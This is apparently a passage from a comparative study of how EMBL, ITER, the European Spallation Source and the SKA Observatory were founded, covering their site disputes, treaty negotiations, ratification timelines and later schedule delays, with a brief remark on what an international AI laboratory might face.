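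Serious argument over the laboratory began in April 1967, when government delegates considered it. France and Italy supported it, and France hoped to host it in Nice. Britain, Sweden and West Germany thought the plan premature. The British delegates relied on advice from the Medical Research Council and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. They argued that EMBO's programmes would divide European science by discipline and take resources from universities.

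British advisers proposed a "split lab" instead, a federation of existing centres in Cambridge, France and West Germany. It would be cheaper than a new laboratory and would keep researchers in contact with universities. It also suited Britain, which already led the field and did not need a shared laboratory to keep its lead. This self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the British were right that EMBO had offered little evidence for its claims.

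EMBO's supporters replied that biologists with different skills would learn more from one another under one roof. They also wanted to give young Europeans a reason not to leave for the United States. Weisskopf answered the fear about universities by pointing to CERN, which he said had trained future professors for its members.

The German chemist Manfred Eigen asked twenty German scientists whether Europe needed the institute. All agreed that it would do something no national institute could, but none would commit to working there full time. Eigen also warned that governments would not spend money just to help scientists exchange ideas. The Oxford biochemist Rodney Porter thought expensive shared instruments were the only overwhelming argument for the institute. Both men were pointing to the weakness that Kendrew later described.

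The biologists' next plan, of December 1967, made the problem worse. It called for 385 staff in the first year and 567 after four years. Running the laboratory would cost $8 million to $9 million a year, at least four times the figure in Kendrew's draft.

The Royal Society held a special meeting on the question in October 1969, where the Oxford cell biologist Henry Harris and the biochemist Hans Kornberg led the opposition. Kendrew and his Cambridge colleague Sydney Brenner defended the laboratory. But a month later, when 42 scientists met beside Lake Constance to revise the plan, Brenner conceded that molecular biology was no longer poorly supported in Europe. He warned that the project would never get past discussion unless someone started it, and suggested beginning with 30 to 50 researchers.

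The next plan was between a fifth and a quarter the size of the previous one. It gave priority to developing instruments and included a station at DESY, an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg whose machine could supply intense X-rays. The station would give biologists the big machine they had lacked, which others had already paid for.

British advisers accepted this plan in February 1970. They thought the size was right and the research would be hard to fund at home. In April every government delegation supported it except Sweden's, which had some reservations.

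Kendrew gave two British education ministers, Shirley Williams and Margaret Thatcher, the political credit for Britain's decision to join. He said Thatcher took home a foot-thick file one weekend and returned on Monday ready to join. She may have made the final decision, but she took office in June 1970, after the British advisers had changed their minds. The smaller plan better explains why Britain changed its position.

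The dispute had lasted about three years, and no article in the CERN Convention could have shortened it. An international AI laboratory would probably face the same question, because companies and universities already do much of the research it would do.

### How EMBC led to the laboratory

While the biologists were arguing, governments were negotiating a treaty to pay for EMBO's fellowships and courses. The treaty created the European Molecular Biology Conference (EMBC), a body of government representatives. In January 1968, Britain was alone in opposing even this. It later joined reluctantly, largely because it was trying to enter the European Communities and did not want to be isolated.

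The other governments had hoped to sign in May 1968. They signed on 13 February 1969, nine months late, after West Germany insisted on German as an official language.

Article II of the treaty allowed members to set up "Special Projects" besides the fellowships and courses. Kendrew therefore had a forum in which to seek approval for the laboratory, and did not first have to persuade governments to create one.

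EMBC paid for further studies of the laboratory in June 1969 and set up working groups in 1971 that helped prepare a draft agreement. On 28 June 1972 it approved the laboratory as a Special Project.

The laboratory still needed its own founding agreement. EMBC's members wanted to protect the laboratory's terms from any later change to the EMBC treaty, and they stated that the laboratory would survive if EMBC ended. A separate agreement also let states choose whether to join the laboratory. Norway and Greece, which had voiced some of the strongest doubts in 1970, could stay in EMBC without paying for it. Ten EMBC members signed the laboratory agreement.

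It is hard to say whether EMBC saved time overall. Governments spent years negotiating it, but three important governments opposed the laboratory in 1967, so trying to negotiate a laboratory treaty directly would probably have failed. Cassata thinks EMBC made the project possible and also served as a legal model for the laboratory's agreement.

The drafters of EMBL's founding agreement had to name a site, unlike the drafters of ESO's. Many biologists wanted the laboratory to be beside CERN. West Germany had recently failed to win CERN's next accelerator and wanted a European laboratory on its own soil, so it formally offered a site near Munich in September 1970. Britain considered offering Culham in Oxfordshire, although the government was about to build a maximum-security prison nearby.

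Several of EMBO's leading scientists had fled the Nazis, fought them or survived their camps, and some disliked the idea of working in Germany. Munich was especially unwelcome because the Nazi party began there. There were also practical objections, since EMBO wanted biologists to meet physicists every day and its site committee paid close attention to canteens.

Competition over EMBL's site ran through 1970 and 1971, whereas CERN's founders had chosen theirs in under five months. Early in 1971 a group from EMBO visited Heidelberg and preferred it. The proposed site there was next to a nuclear physics institute, with a shared canteen within easy walking distance.

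### A good estimate of ratification

In April 1973 the laboratory's Secretary-General told EMBO's members that ratification would take about a year. Ten governments signed the agreement at CERN on 10 May, and it entered into force on 4 July 1974, just under 14 months later. The estimate was only about two months short, so officials who had worked on the laboratory for years could predict this stage quite well.

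The EMBL agreement is dated 10 May 1973, though some accounts, including Cassata's introduction and a line on EMBL's website, date the signing to 1974.

Papanikolaou and Stanescu report that France's ratification brought the agreement into force. CERN, ESO and EMBL therefore each became a legal entity on the day France ratified, though in CERN's case West Germany ratified on the same day. France paid a large share in each case, so a delay in its ratification was more likely to postpone that date than a delay in Denmark's or Belgium's.

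### Starting in borrowed rooms

EMBL had no building of its own in July 1974. The city of Heidelberg had offered temporary accommodation so that it could start quickly, and EMBL dates the start of operations in both Heidelberg and Hamburg to 1974. EMBL later described its early home as a "mishmash of container rooms".

In Hamburg, the scientists were working in a bunker at DESY before EMBL and DESY signed their formal agreement in 1975. A photograph published by EMBL (2014) shows the biophysicist Kenneth Holmes adjusting the first X-ray beam line there in 1974.

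We date EMBL's first operation to 1974, when scientific work began in borrowed rooms. Construction of the Heidelberg laboratory started in 1975, and EMBL inaugurated it in 1978. Using the inauguration date instead would add four years to the lead time.

ESO could not start this way, because its astronomers needed a telescope on a mountaintop and a road to reach it. Biologists could do useful work with modest equipment in temporary rooms, or at another institution's accelerator. EMBL was easier to open because it had no big machine to build, though the lack of one had also made it hard to justify.

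Recruiting people was harder. Kendrew recalled that many senior scientists considered coming but found a reason not to, so he hired mostly younger ones, who had less to give up.

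## Why did ITER take 22 years to become a legal entity?

ITER took 21.9 years to go from first proposal to legal entity, almost twice as long as EMBL and more than four times as long as CERN. Its reactor is a *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that its nuclei fuse and release energy.

The 22 years began with the Geneva summit of November 1985, the first meeting between US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. *ITER Key Historical Events* (Federici, Casci and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gorbachev recommended building a tokamak together. The leaders' published statement was vaguer, calling for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. According to ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* (2025), this was the last item on a long list that also included television coverage of sports.

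The counting rule excludes general appeals for cooperation, so a strict reader could start at the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where the two leaders officially launched the project, and count 21 years.

The count could also start in 1978, when American, European, Japanese and Soviet scientists began studying a reactor called INTOR, which would make it about 29 years. They met in Vienna two to four times a year, for a week or two at a time. But *Project Genesis and Evolution* (Spears, Casci and colleagues, 2026) describes them as comparing notes on what to build, without necessarily planning to build it together.

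| Phase | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| From the summit to the first design work | November 1985 to April 1988 | 2.4 |
| Conceptual design | April 1988 to December 1990 | 2.7 |
| Arranging the next design stage | December 1990 to July 1992 | 1.6 |
| Engineering design | July 1992 to June 1998 | 5.9 |
| Redesign at lower cost | June 1998 to July 2001 | 3.1 |
| Preparing treaty talks | July to November 2001 | 0.3 |
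| Treaty negotiation, including the site dispute | November 2001 to April 2006 | 4.4 |
| From final text to signature | April to November 2006 | 0.6 |
| Ratification | November 2006 to October 2007 | 0.9 |

### A complete design before any commitment

The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community set up a committee after the Reykjavik summit, and it named the project ITER in March 1987. Design work began in April 1988. Teams of 40 to 50 engineers spent several months of each year together in Garching, near Munich.

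The engineers had to reconcile four national plans. The American design had a radius of 3 metres and the Soviet one 6.3 metres. Each team also had its own software for estimating a reactor's performance and cost. The engineers wrote a much simpler program together, checked it against each team's software, and used it to choose the dimensions.

By December 1990 they had settled on a radius of 6 metres. They estimated that the reactor would cost about $6 billion to build at 1989 prices, and $13.1 billion including operation and experiments. The partners kept these figures confidential so they could brief their governments first. The Americans were the most worried about cost.

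The next stage did not start for another 19 months. By the end of 1990, the partners had agreed that engineers should produce a design detailed enough to put out to tender, so that governments could decide on construction. They wanted to contribute about equally. Each also wanted to be able to build the reactor alone if the others dropped out, which meant negotiating rights to the intellectual property. During these months the Soviet Union broke up, and Russia took its place in the project.

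The four partners signed the engineering design agreement in Washington, and work began on 21 July 1992. A scientist on the project told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that it had lost momentum and "a lot of good people".

ITER's partners at first committed only to design work and left the decision to build for later, whereas CERN's founders had committed their governments to an accelerator while physicists were still changing its design. ITER's partners had good reason to wait, because nobody knew how large a tokamak had to be for *ignition*, the point at which fusion keeps the gas hot without outside heating. Some European experts thought only a radius of 7.5 metres would make ignition certain. A larger machine would cost more, so governments that signed early would have been agreeing to an unknown price.

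### Governments reject the price

In July 1992 experts expected the engineering design to take about six years, and it did. The ITER Council, which represented the partners' governments, approved the final design in June 1998.

On 22 December 1997 the partners discussed the possibility that they could not afford to build the reactor, and raised the idea of a less ambitious machine at about half the cost. Six months later the Council approved the full-size design, although its members were unlikely to build it.

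The United States left the project in December 1998 because of the cost. It had also failed to follow through on an earlier plan for fusion. In 1980 Congress passed an act that called for doubling the fusion budget and building a demonstration plant by about 2000, but the next administration did not support the programme.

The partners had already been discussing a cheaper reactor for a year when the United States withdrew, so the withdrawal did not cause the redesign. But the project lost one of its four roughly equal contributors and its design office in San Diego. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on from Garching in Germany and Naka in Japan.

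The engineers saved money by giving up ignition as the target. The new reactor would produce about ten times as much fusion power as the heating power its gas absorbed, but it would always need some outside heating. The Council approved this design in July 2001.

Governments could probably have avoided some of these three years. They had a cost estimate from 1990 and knew the Americans were worried about it, yet they ordered a complete design of an ignition machine without first agreeing on how much they would pay.

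### Cadarache or Rokkasho

Formal treaty negotiations began in November 2001 between Canada, Japan, Russia and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, through which EU countries take part in ITER. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) records several later changes in membership. China and the United States joined the talks in February 2003, and South Korea joined in June. Canada left that December, and India joined in December 2005.

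Canada offered the first site, on the shore of Lake Ontario. In June 2002 Japan proposed Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. Europe had two candidates, Vandellòs in Spain and Cadarache in France. It did not choose between them until November 2003, when its ministers voted unanimously for Cadarache, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics. The privately run Canadian consortium withdrew on 23 December.

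The two remaining candidate sites were Cadarache, in France, and Rokkasho, in Japan. Europe, Russia and China supported Cadarache, while Japan, the United States and South Korea supported Rokkasho. The six participants were trying to decide by consensus but were evenly divided.

The stand-off lasted 18 months. On 28 June 2005, ministers meeting in Moscow chose Cadarache after Europe and Japan had worked out what the loser would receive. Europe and Japan would each put €339 million into other fusion projects in Japan. Europe would also transfer to Japanese suppliers some of the components it had been due to provide, worth about 10% of ITER's construction costs. It would support a Japanese candidate for Director-General and accept a larger share of Japanese staff than Japan's contribution justified.

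Under this bargain Europe paid half the construction costs and got the reactor. Japan paid 10%, but its industry could expect orders worth about twice that. Kaname Ikeda, a former Japanese deputy minister, became the first Director-General.

The dispute over the site probably delayed the treaty by less than 18 months, because officials could work on other articles in the meantime. Even after the Moscow meeting, they needed another nine months to finish the text.

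The new members seem to have caused little delay. China, the United States and South Korea had joined before Europe chose between its two candidate sites, so the existing members were not waiting for them. But the United States and South Korea both backed Japan's site, Rokkasho, and without their support Japan would have been more isolated.

India joined the negotiations only four months before the text was ready. With six parties, Europe's 50% and five shares of 10% had added up to 100%, and a seventh party brought the total to 110%. The negotiators scaled the shares down to five elevenths for Europe and one eleventh for each of the others. They kept the surplus as a reserve, which the Council could call on by unanimous vote. Adjusting the shares can have taken a few months at most.

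### Seven ratifications in eleven months

The negotiators adopted their final report on 1 April 2006. On 19 May, the European Commission asked EU ministers to approve the agreement. The seven parties signed it in Paris on 21 November, exactly 21 years after the Geneva summit ended. It entered into force on 24 October 2007, once all seven had ratified it.

Ratification took eleven months, compared with fourteen or fifteen for CERN, ESO and EMBL. This is surprising, because any of the seven parties could have held up the agreement by not ratifying it.

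One explanation is that the Commission could conclude the agreement for Euratom once EU ministers approved, without waiting for each country's parliament to ratify.

The negotiators also put the organization's legal privileges and immunities into a separate agreement. The United States did not have to join that agreement, because it could grant the same protections under existing American law. This probably removed a possible cause of delay in Washington.

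A third explanation is that the governments had already settled their main disagreements. The United States had left over the cost and come back, and Japan had accepted that it would not host the reactor.

The parties had less reason to hurry during these eleven months because they had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally and an interim organization was already at work. Contractors began to clear the site in January 2007.

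### How much of the delay came from governments?

Engineers worked on the two planned design stages for 8.6 of the 21.9 years. Governments spent another 10.2 years arranging the next stage, negotiating, signing or ratifying. Engineers spent the remaining 3.1 years redesigning ITER because governments would not pay for the first version. If we count the redesign as a delay caused by governments, their share rises to 13.3 years, or about 60% of the total.

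The dates behind these totals are reliable, but the division is rough because the two kinds of work overlapped. EU ministers authorized the Commission to negotiate in November 2000, eight months before the Council approved the smaller reactor, so some preparation for the treaty took place during the redesign. Engineers also kept working while governments finished the treaty. More than 150 experts spent a year reviewing the design and by September 2007 had defined 14 major changes. Federici and colleagues note that the official design documents still dated from 2001.

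A bigger difficulty is that governments had chosen to wait for the engineers. They could have signed a treaty in 1991 based on the conceptual design and left the detailed engineering to the new organization. The engineers were still making major changes in 2007, so a finished design was not a legal or practical requirement for founding ITER.

Signing in 1991 might have gone badly, though, because the partners would have founded an organization to build a reactor that they later found too expensive, and the United States might have left it in 1998 anyway. The years of design gave governments a realistic idea of the price before they were bound to pay it. Engineering seems to account for at most 8.6 years of the delay, and more determined governments could probably have shortened that.

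### First plasma moves from 2016 to 2034

ITER has been a legal entity since 2007 but has not yet produced its first plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas that fusion requires. A later milestone is running on deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that ITER needs to produce large amounts of fusion power.

| Schedule | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected at signature | about 2016 | |
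| Before July 2010 | 2018 | 2026 |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 (start of research) | 2039 |

The first row is the least certain. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026), a Turkish newspaper article, puts the original target in the mid-2010s and the total delay at about 18 years, which implies 2016. That would fit the ten years the partners expected construction to take. But World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* gives 2018 as the original date and reports the change the Council made in July 2010. ITER also had a target of 2020 before moving it to 2025.

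The partners expected to build the reactor in about a decade, but it will take more than 26 years from the organization's founding. ITER's slides on the 2024 schedule list late deliveries, quality problems, difficulties with the regulator, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans" as reasons for the delay.

The most damaging problems were in the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma. It consists of nine sectors, each weighing about 440 tonnes before engineers attach magnets and a thermal shield. In November 2021 engineers found cracks in the thermal shields' cooling pipes. They lowered the first complete sector into place in May 2022, but later found that its edges were too misshapen to weld to the neighbouring sectors, and had to lift it out in July 2023.

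The founding agreement may have contributed to these problems. Members supply more than 80% of the construction resources in kind, and the negotiators split the components into about 90 packages so that each member's industry would get some of the work. South Korea built four of the vessel's nine sectors and Europe built five. This division helped governments agree, but it made it harder for any one engineer or company to ensure that the pieces fitted. A single manufacturer might still have made similar mistakes, because nobody had built such a vessel before.

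ITER had to give up the 2025 date to repair the defects. Nuclear Engineering International reports that meeting the date would have required running a machine with known faults. In June 2024, ITER's managers proposed a new schedule, with research starting in 2034. The Council endorsed the overall approach that November, according to ITER (2024).

The 2025 and 2034 dates refer to different events, so the nine-year gap between them overstates the delay. The old plan was for a brief, low-power test in an incomplete machine, followed by more assembly. Under the new plan, engineers will install more of the machine first and then move quickly from first plasma to 27 months of research. Two later milestones are easier to compare. ITER expects to reach full magnetic energy in 2036 instead of 2033, and to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039 instead of 2035. The delay to the main scientific programme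 is therefore three or four years.

Some recent accounts give 2033 for first plasma. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026), for example, reports that ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, announced a delay to 2033 at the earliest. The official target for the start of research is 2034.

Assembly has gone better since the new schedule of 2024. In November 2025 the Council found the project somewhat ahead of that schedule (ITER, 2025). In June 2026 it was still measuring progress against the same schedule and welcomed the project's overall performance (ITER, 2026). Engineers installed the seventh of the nine sections on 25 and 26 November 2026. *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (Chip.pl, 2026) reports that assembly was then about six months ahead of schedule, with the last two sections due by mid-2027.

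ITER has not moved the start of research earlier as a result. If research begins in 2034 as planned, it will start 48 to 49 years after the Geneva summit.

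## How were the European Spallation Source and the SKA Observatory founded?

Scientists drew up the first plans for the European Spallation Source (ESS) and the Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO) in the early 1990s. ESS became a legal entity in 2015, after more than 20 years, and SKAO in 2021, after about 30. Eleven countries created ESS by applying to the European Commission under an existing EU regulation. SKAO's founders negotiated a new treaty and then had to wait for governments to ratify it.

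| Step | ESS | SKAO |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | early 1990s | 1991 |
| Choice of site | May 2009 | May 2012 |
| Signature | no treaty to sign | 12 March 2019 |
| Legal entity | 31 August 2015 | 15 January 2021 |
| Start of construction | 2014 | 2021 |
| First operation | planned for early 2027 | in June 2026, expected within months |

The first row is the least certain. Planning for ESS started gradually among several laboratories, so the table gives no exact year. For SKAO, the count starts with a 1991 conference paper in which the British astronomer Peter Wilkinson described a radio telescope with a square kilometre of collecting area. The Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy's 2021 announcement, *The Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO) is Born*, also dates the first discussions to 30 years earlier. A stricter count could start in September 1993, when the International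 Union of Radio Science set up a working group to plan the telescope internationally. The founding would then have taken 27 years, still the longest of the six.

### A neutron source without a host

A spallation source fires protons at a heavy metal target, and the collisions release neutrons that researchers use to study materials. Laboratories in Germany and Britain led the early planning for a European source far more powerful than any then running. In the late 1990s the OECD recommended large new sources in North America, Asia and Europe. The American and Japanese sources were both producing neutrons by 2008.

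Europe had a design for the European Spallation Source but no government willing to host it. Supporters presented their plans in Bonn in 2002. Early in 2003 Germany decided to fund other large facilities, Britain did not take Germany's place, and most of the planning stopped.

*European Spallation Source update* (Fragneto, 2024) dates the completed European design to 2003, the year the project stalled, so the engineering was not the obstacle. In the same year, a forum of government representatives that advises on shared research facilities concluded that Europe needed a 5-megawatt source with 22 instruments. ITER's partners had also finished a design before they had a site, but governments were offering to host it.

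Lund in Sweden, Bilbao in Spain and Debrecen in Hungary eventually became the candidate sites. In May 2009, six years after the design was finished, most of the interested countries backed Lund, which Sweden and Denmark had proposed together. The two governments later agreed to pay almost half the construction cost, and their willingness to pay probably explains much of why the project revived.

The site decision did not commit the other countries to paying. On 3 February 2011 they signed a memorandum that covered a design update and stated their intention to take part in construction. They extended it in 2012 and 2014. Construction began in 2014 under ESS AB, a company owned by the Swedish and Danish governments, while the partners were still setting up the permanent organization.

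### How is an ERIC created?

The permanent organization is a European Research Infrastructure Consortium, or ERIC. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2009) sets out the procedure:

1. The prospective members agree on statutes, which fix the tasks, seat, governing bodies, contributions and voting rights.
2. They send the European Commission a written application with the proposed statutes, a scientific and technical description, and a declaration by the host state. In the declaration, the host recognizes the ERIC as an international body for the purposes of value-added tax and excise duty.
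3. The Commission obtains the views of independent experts and can ask the applicants to complete or amend their application.
4. A committee of EU member states gives its opinion, and the Commission accepts or rejects the application. It must reject one that lacks the host's declaration.
5. The Commission publishes its decision, and the ERIC acquires legal personality on the day the decision takes effect.

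EU states do not need to ratify anything, because the regulation already binds them and requires them to give every ERIC full legal capacity. The regulation sets the Commission no deadline for assessing an application, so a difficult one could still take a long time. Unlike a Joint Undertaking, an ERIC does not need the EU as a member or funder.

The procedure was well established by the time ESS used it. ESS was the eleventh ERIC in Europe, according to its *European Spallation Source in Lund is Scandinavia's First ERIC* (2015).

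Nine of the eleven founders belonged to the EU. The other two, Norway and Switzerland, had to recognize the ERIC's legal personality themselves and give it equivalent tax treatment.

The regulation originally required three EU states as members and gave EU states together a majority of the votes. The Council of the European Union amended it in December 2013. The membership rule in the ESS statutes requires at least one EU state and at least two other countries that are either EU states or associated countries, which are outside the EU but pay into its research programme. Associated countries also count towards the required majority. ESS would have satisfied the old rule too, since its EU members held about 93% of the votes.

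ESS became a legal entity less than two months after its new council first met. The council held its constituting meeting in Lund on 2 and 3 July 2015, as ESS (2015) reported. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/1478* (2015) is dated 19 August. The European Commission published it on 28 August and it took effect three days later, so ESS became a legal entity on 31 August, the date in EU Monitor's *Implementing decision 2015/1478* (2015). ESS's press release, *European Commission Establishes the European Spallation Source as a European Research Infrastructure*, gives 28 August instead. The company handed over its staff, property and obligations to the new organization on 1 October.

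### What did ESS's founders still have to negotiate?

Under the procedure, the governments had to settle the hardest subject, money, among themselves. They capped the construction cost at €1,843 million at January 2013 prices and listed each founder's contribution in the statutes.

| Founding member | Contribution (€ million) | Share of the cost limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 645 | 35.0 |
| Denmark | 230 | 12.5 |
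| Germany | 202.5 | 11.0 |
| France | 147 | 8.0 |
| Italy | 110.6 | 6.0 |
| Switzerland | 64.5 | 3.5 |
| Norway | 46.07 | 2.5 |
| Poland | 33.2 | 1.8 |
| Hungary | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| Czech Republic | 5.52 | 0.3 |
| Estonia | 4.61 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,506.6 | 81.7 |

Most of the sums are round percentages of the cost limit, so the governments seem to have negotiated percentages, much as CERN's founders did, and then converted them into euros. The *Statutes of the European Spallation Source ERIC* (2021) corrects the Czech contribution to €36.86 million, which is 2% of the limit.

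When ESS was founded, about €336 million, or 18%, of its construction cost was still not covered. Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom had joined as observers, without votes, and the founders hoped they would become paying members. The regulation did not require an ERIC to have all its construction money at its founding. CERN's convention also took effect before every state had ratified it, but its drafters had required 75% of the contributions to be covered first.

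Members could pay in cash or in kind, so the governments also had to agree on a price for each component. They used a cost book from March 2013 and attached rules on in-kind contributions to the statutes. More than 40 institutions became partners in the construction. Ten years after the founding, Estonia became the first member to deliver everything it had promised in kind, according to the University of Tartu's *Estonia is the first country to fully deliver its in-kind contribution* (2025). Estonia's contribution was the smallest in the corrected statutes.

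Until operation begins, each ESS member has votes in proportion to its contribution to construction. Sweden started with about 43% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needed a 67% majority. Sweden and Denmark together had 58%, but they could not outvote all the other members, because a decision also fails if more than half the members oppose it.

Richard Woolley had wanted the same link between votes and payments at ESO. At ESS, that link may have made it easier for Sweden to accept such a large bill.

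Some decisions, including any increase in the construction cost, need every member's agreement. This protects the smaller contributors from paying for overruns they have not approved, but it also means an overrun would reopen the negotiation.

ESS soon went over budget. Science|Business' *Spiralling bill for huge EU research neutron project sees schedule slip* reported an overrun of at least €150 million because of higher prices for concrete, steel, staff and earthquake insurance. In December 2021 the Council unanimously approved a plan that would cost about €550 million more, including about €400 million for operation in 2026 and 2027, but it had not yet agreed who would pay. ESS later reported that the 13 members were still discussing the funding. A year after the plan was approved, Research Professional News' *Member countries agree to cover cost hike after Covid-19 pandemic delays construction*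 reported that they intended to cover the extra cost.

### From 2020 to 2028

The founders hoped to have ESS running by 2020. Its managers have since moved the opening several times.

| Date of schedule | First protons on the target | Opening to users |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | by 2020 |
| 2018 | | 2022 to 2023 |
| Before December 2021 | | late 2025 |
| December 2021 | | late 2027 |
| October 2023 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
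| April 2026 | January 2027 | early 2028 |

In 2018, ESS planned to commission the first instruments in 2022, with experiments to follow (ESS 2018). The 2021 and 2023 plans give dates for different events, so those dates can't be compared directly. ESS (2021) gave late 2027 for full operation, while ESS (2023) gave November 2026 for the start of the user programme and expected to finish commissioning the fifteenth instrument a year later.

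ESS blamed the two-year delay of 2021 largely on the pandemic, which had held up deliveries and installation. This is plausible, but the opening had already slipped by two or three years before the pandemic.

*European Spallation Source update* (Fragneto, 2026) lists two technical causes of the most recent delay: a power event and damage to the moderator and reflector plug, which sits beside the target and slows neutrons to useful speeds. A replacement plug was due in October 2026, and its delivery determined the new date for the first protons on the target, 27 January 2027. In July, ESS (2026) still planned the first neutrons for early 2027.

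The accelerator is further along. In May 2025 engineers sent protons along its full length into a *beam dump*, a block that absorbs them. They did so again in 2026 with much longer pulses. These tests do not count as first operation because no protons struck the target and no researcher received neutrons.

ESS will also open with less power and fewer instruments than its founders planned. The founding statutes refer to a 5-megawatt source with 22 instruments. The present project is for 15 instruments and an accelerator capable of 2 megawatts. Its managers aim to demonstrate about half a megawatt and to have seven to ten instruments available when users arrive.

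The European Spallation Source's statutes barred members from leaving before 31 December 2026. Under the schedule in 2015, a member would have had to stay for about six years of experiments. Under the current schedule, a member could have given the required three years' notice and left a month before the facility is due to produce its first neutrons.

### SKAO's founders use both sites

By 2006, SKAO's astronomers had two serious candidate sites, Australia and South Africa. Both countries built smaller radio telescopes to strengthen their bids. In May 2012 the project's members decided to use both sites.

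They could do this because the observatory needed two separate kinds of antenna. South Africa will have 197 dishes: 133 new ones, each 15 metres across, and the 64 slightly smaller dishes of its existing MeerKAT telescope. Western Australia will have 131,072 antennas, each about two metres tall, that receive lower frequencies. ITER's partners, who could not divide a fusion reactor between two countries, had spent 18 months choosing between France and Japan. Dividing SKAO must have increased the cost of roads, power and computing, but there was no losing candidate to compensate.

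Talks on the SKAO treaty began in the autumn of 2015, more than three years after the site decision. *Founding Members sign SKA Observatory treaty* (Cavallaro, 2019) reports that they lasted three and a half years. CERN's provisional Council had written CERN's convention in 14 months. A shortage of models cannot explain the difference, because SKAO's negotiators could consult the conventions of CERN and ESO. One likely reason is that nine governments from four continents took part, with less experience of running laboratories together than CERN's European members have today, although CERN's founders had no such experience either.

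The negotiators gave each member one vote and agreed that access to the telescopes would normally be in proportion to each member's share of the project.

The three and a half years of talks on the SKA Observatory's convention left many decisions for later. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's text of the convention makes the new council responsible for policies on procurement, operations, access and intellectual property, each of which it must approve unanimously. The project lost little time because officials drafted many of the observatory's policies while governments were ratifying the convention, so the council could approve a first set at its opening meeting.

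Seven states signed the SKA Observatory convention in Rome on 12 March 2019: Australia, China, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, South Africa and the United Kingdom. India and Sweden had taken part in the talks but needed more time for domestic procedures before signing. New Zealand was entitled to sign but did not.

### Which ratification founded SKAO?

The convention would take effect thirty days after Australia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and any two other signatories had ratified it. The FCDO, the British foreign ministry, publishes the date on which each state deposited its instrument of ratification.

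| Order | State | Deposit | Required hosts so far | Other signatories so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Netherlands | 31 July 2019 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | South Africa | 29 May 2020 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | Australia | 28 September 2020 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | Italy | 30 November 2020 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| 5 | United Kingdom | 16 December 2020 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

Italy's deposit met the requirement for two other signatories, so only the United Kingdom's deposit was still needed. SKAO became a legal entity on 15 January 2021, thirty days after the British deposit.

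Britain could have brought that date forward by only 16 days unless Italy had also moved faster. Even if Britain had deposited its instrument in early 2020, the convention could not have entered into force until Australia and then Italy had deposited theirs. After 30 November, only Britain's instrument was missing, and no other government's could replace it.

If Italy had not ratified, the convention would still have taken effect on 25 February 2021, about six weeks later than it did, because Portugal deposited its instrument on 26 January.

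The five states took 16 months on average to ratify the convention, but it needed all five ratifications to take effect. The fifth took 21 months, and the notice period added another month. A forecast based on the average would have put the founding date about six months too early.

SKAO became a legal entity 22 months after its convention was signed, a longer interval than for CERN, ESO, EMBL or ITER. The pandemic covered the last ten months, when four of the five states deposited their instruments, and may have slowed their parliaments. SKAO's negotiators, unlike ITER's, put the privileges and immunities into the convention itself, so governments had to accept both together, which may also have slowed some of them. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

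News reports and press releases are unreliable for these dates because they may say a country has ratified when its parliament votes or its president signs, weeks or months before the foreign ministry deposits the instrument. *UK ratifies SKA Observatory Convention*, published in December 2020 by the British research funding body UKRI, lists Portugal among the states that had already ratified, but Portugal deposited its instrument six weeks after Britain. The Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy's announcement also includes Portugal's ratification among those that led to the founding, and gives the signing date as 13 March.

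The order matters for working out which state set the date. Italy's deposit was necessary until the end of November, though a reader who relied on the British announcement would conclude that the convention had enough other signatories without Italy.

### Building the telescopes

SKAO's council approved construction in mid-2021, and work formally began that July. Construction was supposed to take eight years, so if it stayed on schedule, the observatory would be complete in 2029, about 38 years after Wilkinson's paper.

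In March 2025 SKAO released the first image from its Australian site, made with 1,024 antennas, fewer than 1% of the planned number. The image was an equipment test, so it does not count as first operation under the counting rule. At the launch in 2021, SKAO had expected early science in the mid-2020s. SKAO's *France becomes the 14th member state of SKA Observatory* (2026), published in June, still places early science operations "in the coming months".

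Astronomers can start using the SKA before its last antenna is installed, because even a small part of an array can observe the sky, but researchers can't use ESS until its accelerator, target and at least one instrument work together.

### What did the ERIC route save?

ESS took 6.3 years from the choice of its site to legal existence. SKAO took 8.6 years, which is 2.4 years longer, including 1.8 years for ratification. This suggests that the ERIC procedure saved ESS's founders one to two years.

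The estimate is rough because two organizations are too few to isolate the effect of a legal form, and ESS had fewer distant partners and a generous host. ESS came into legal existence two months after its council's constituting meeting. That period excludes the Commission's earlier work on the application and the time the governments needed to agree on statutes, so it is not comparable with SKAO's 22 months from signature.

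The two can also be compared from when governments first made a joint written commitment or began negotiating. ESS took 4.6 years from the memorandum of February 2011 to legal existence, and SKAO took about 5.3 years from the start of treaty talks. On this measure the ERIC saved less than a year, but the memorandum was not the start of negotiations on the statutes, so the starting points only roughly correspond.

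The procedure did not shorten the longest delay, which was the search for a host that took up ESS's first 15 years or more. A faster legal form could not have made Germany or Britain pay in 2003. Governments still had to argue over shares, and argue again when the cost rose.

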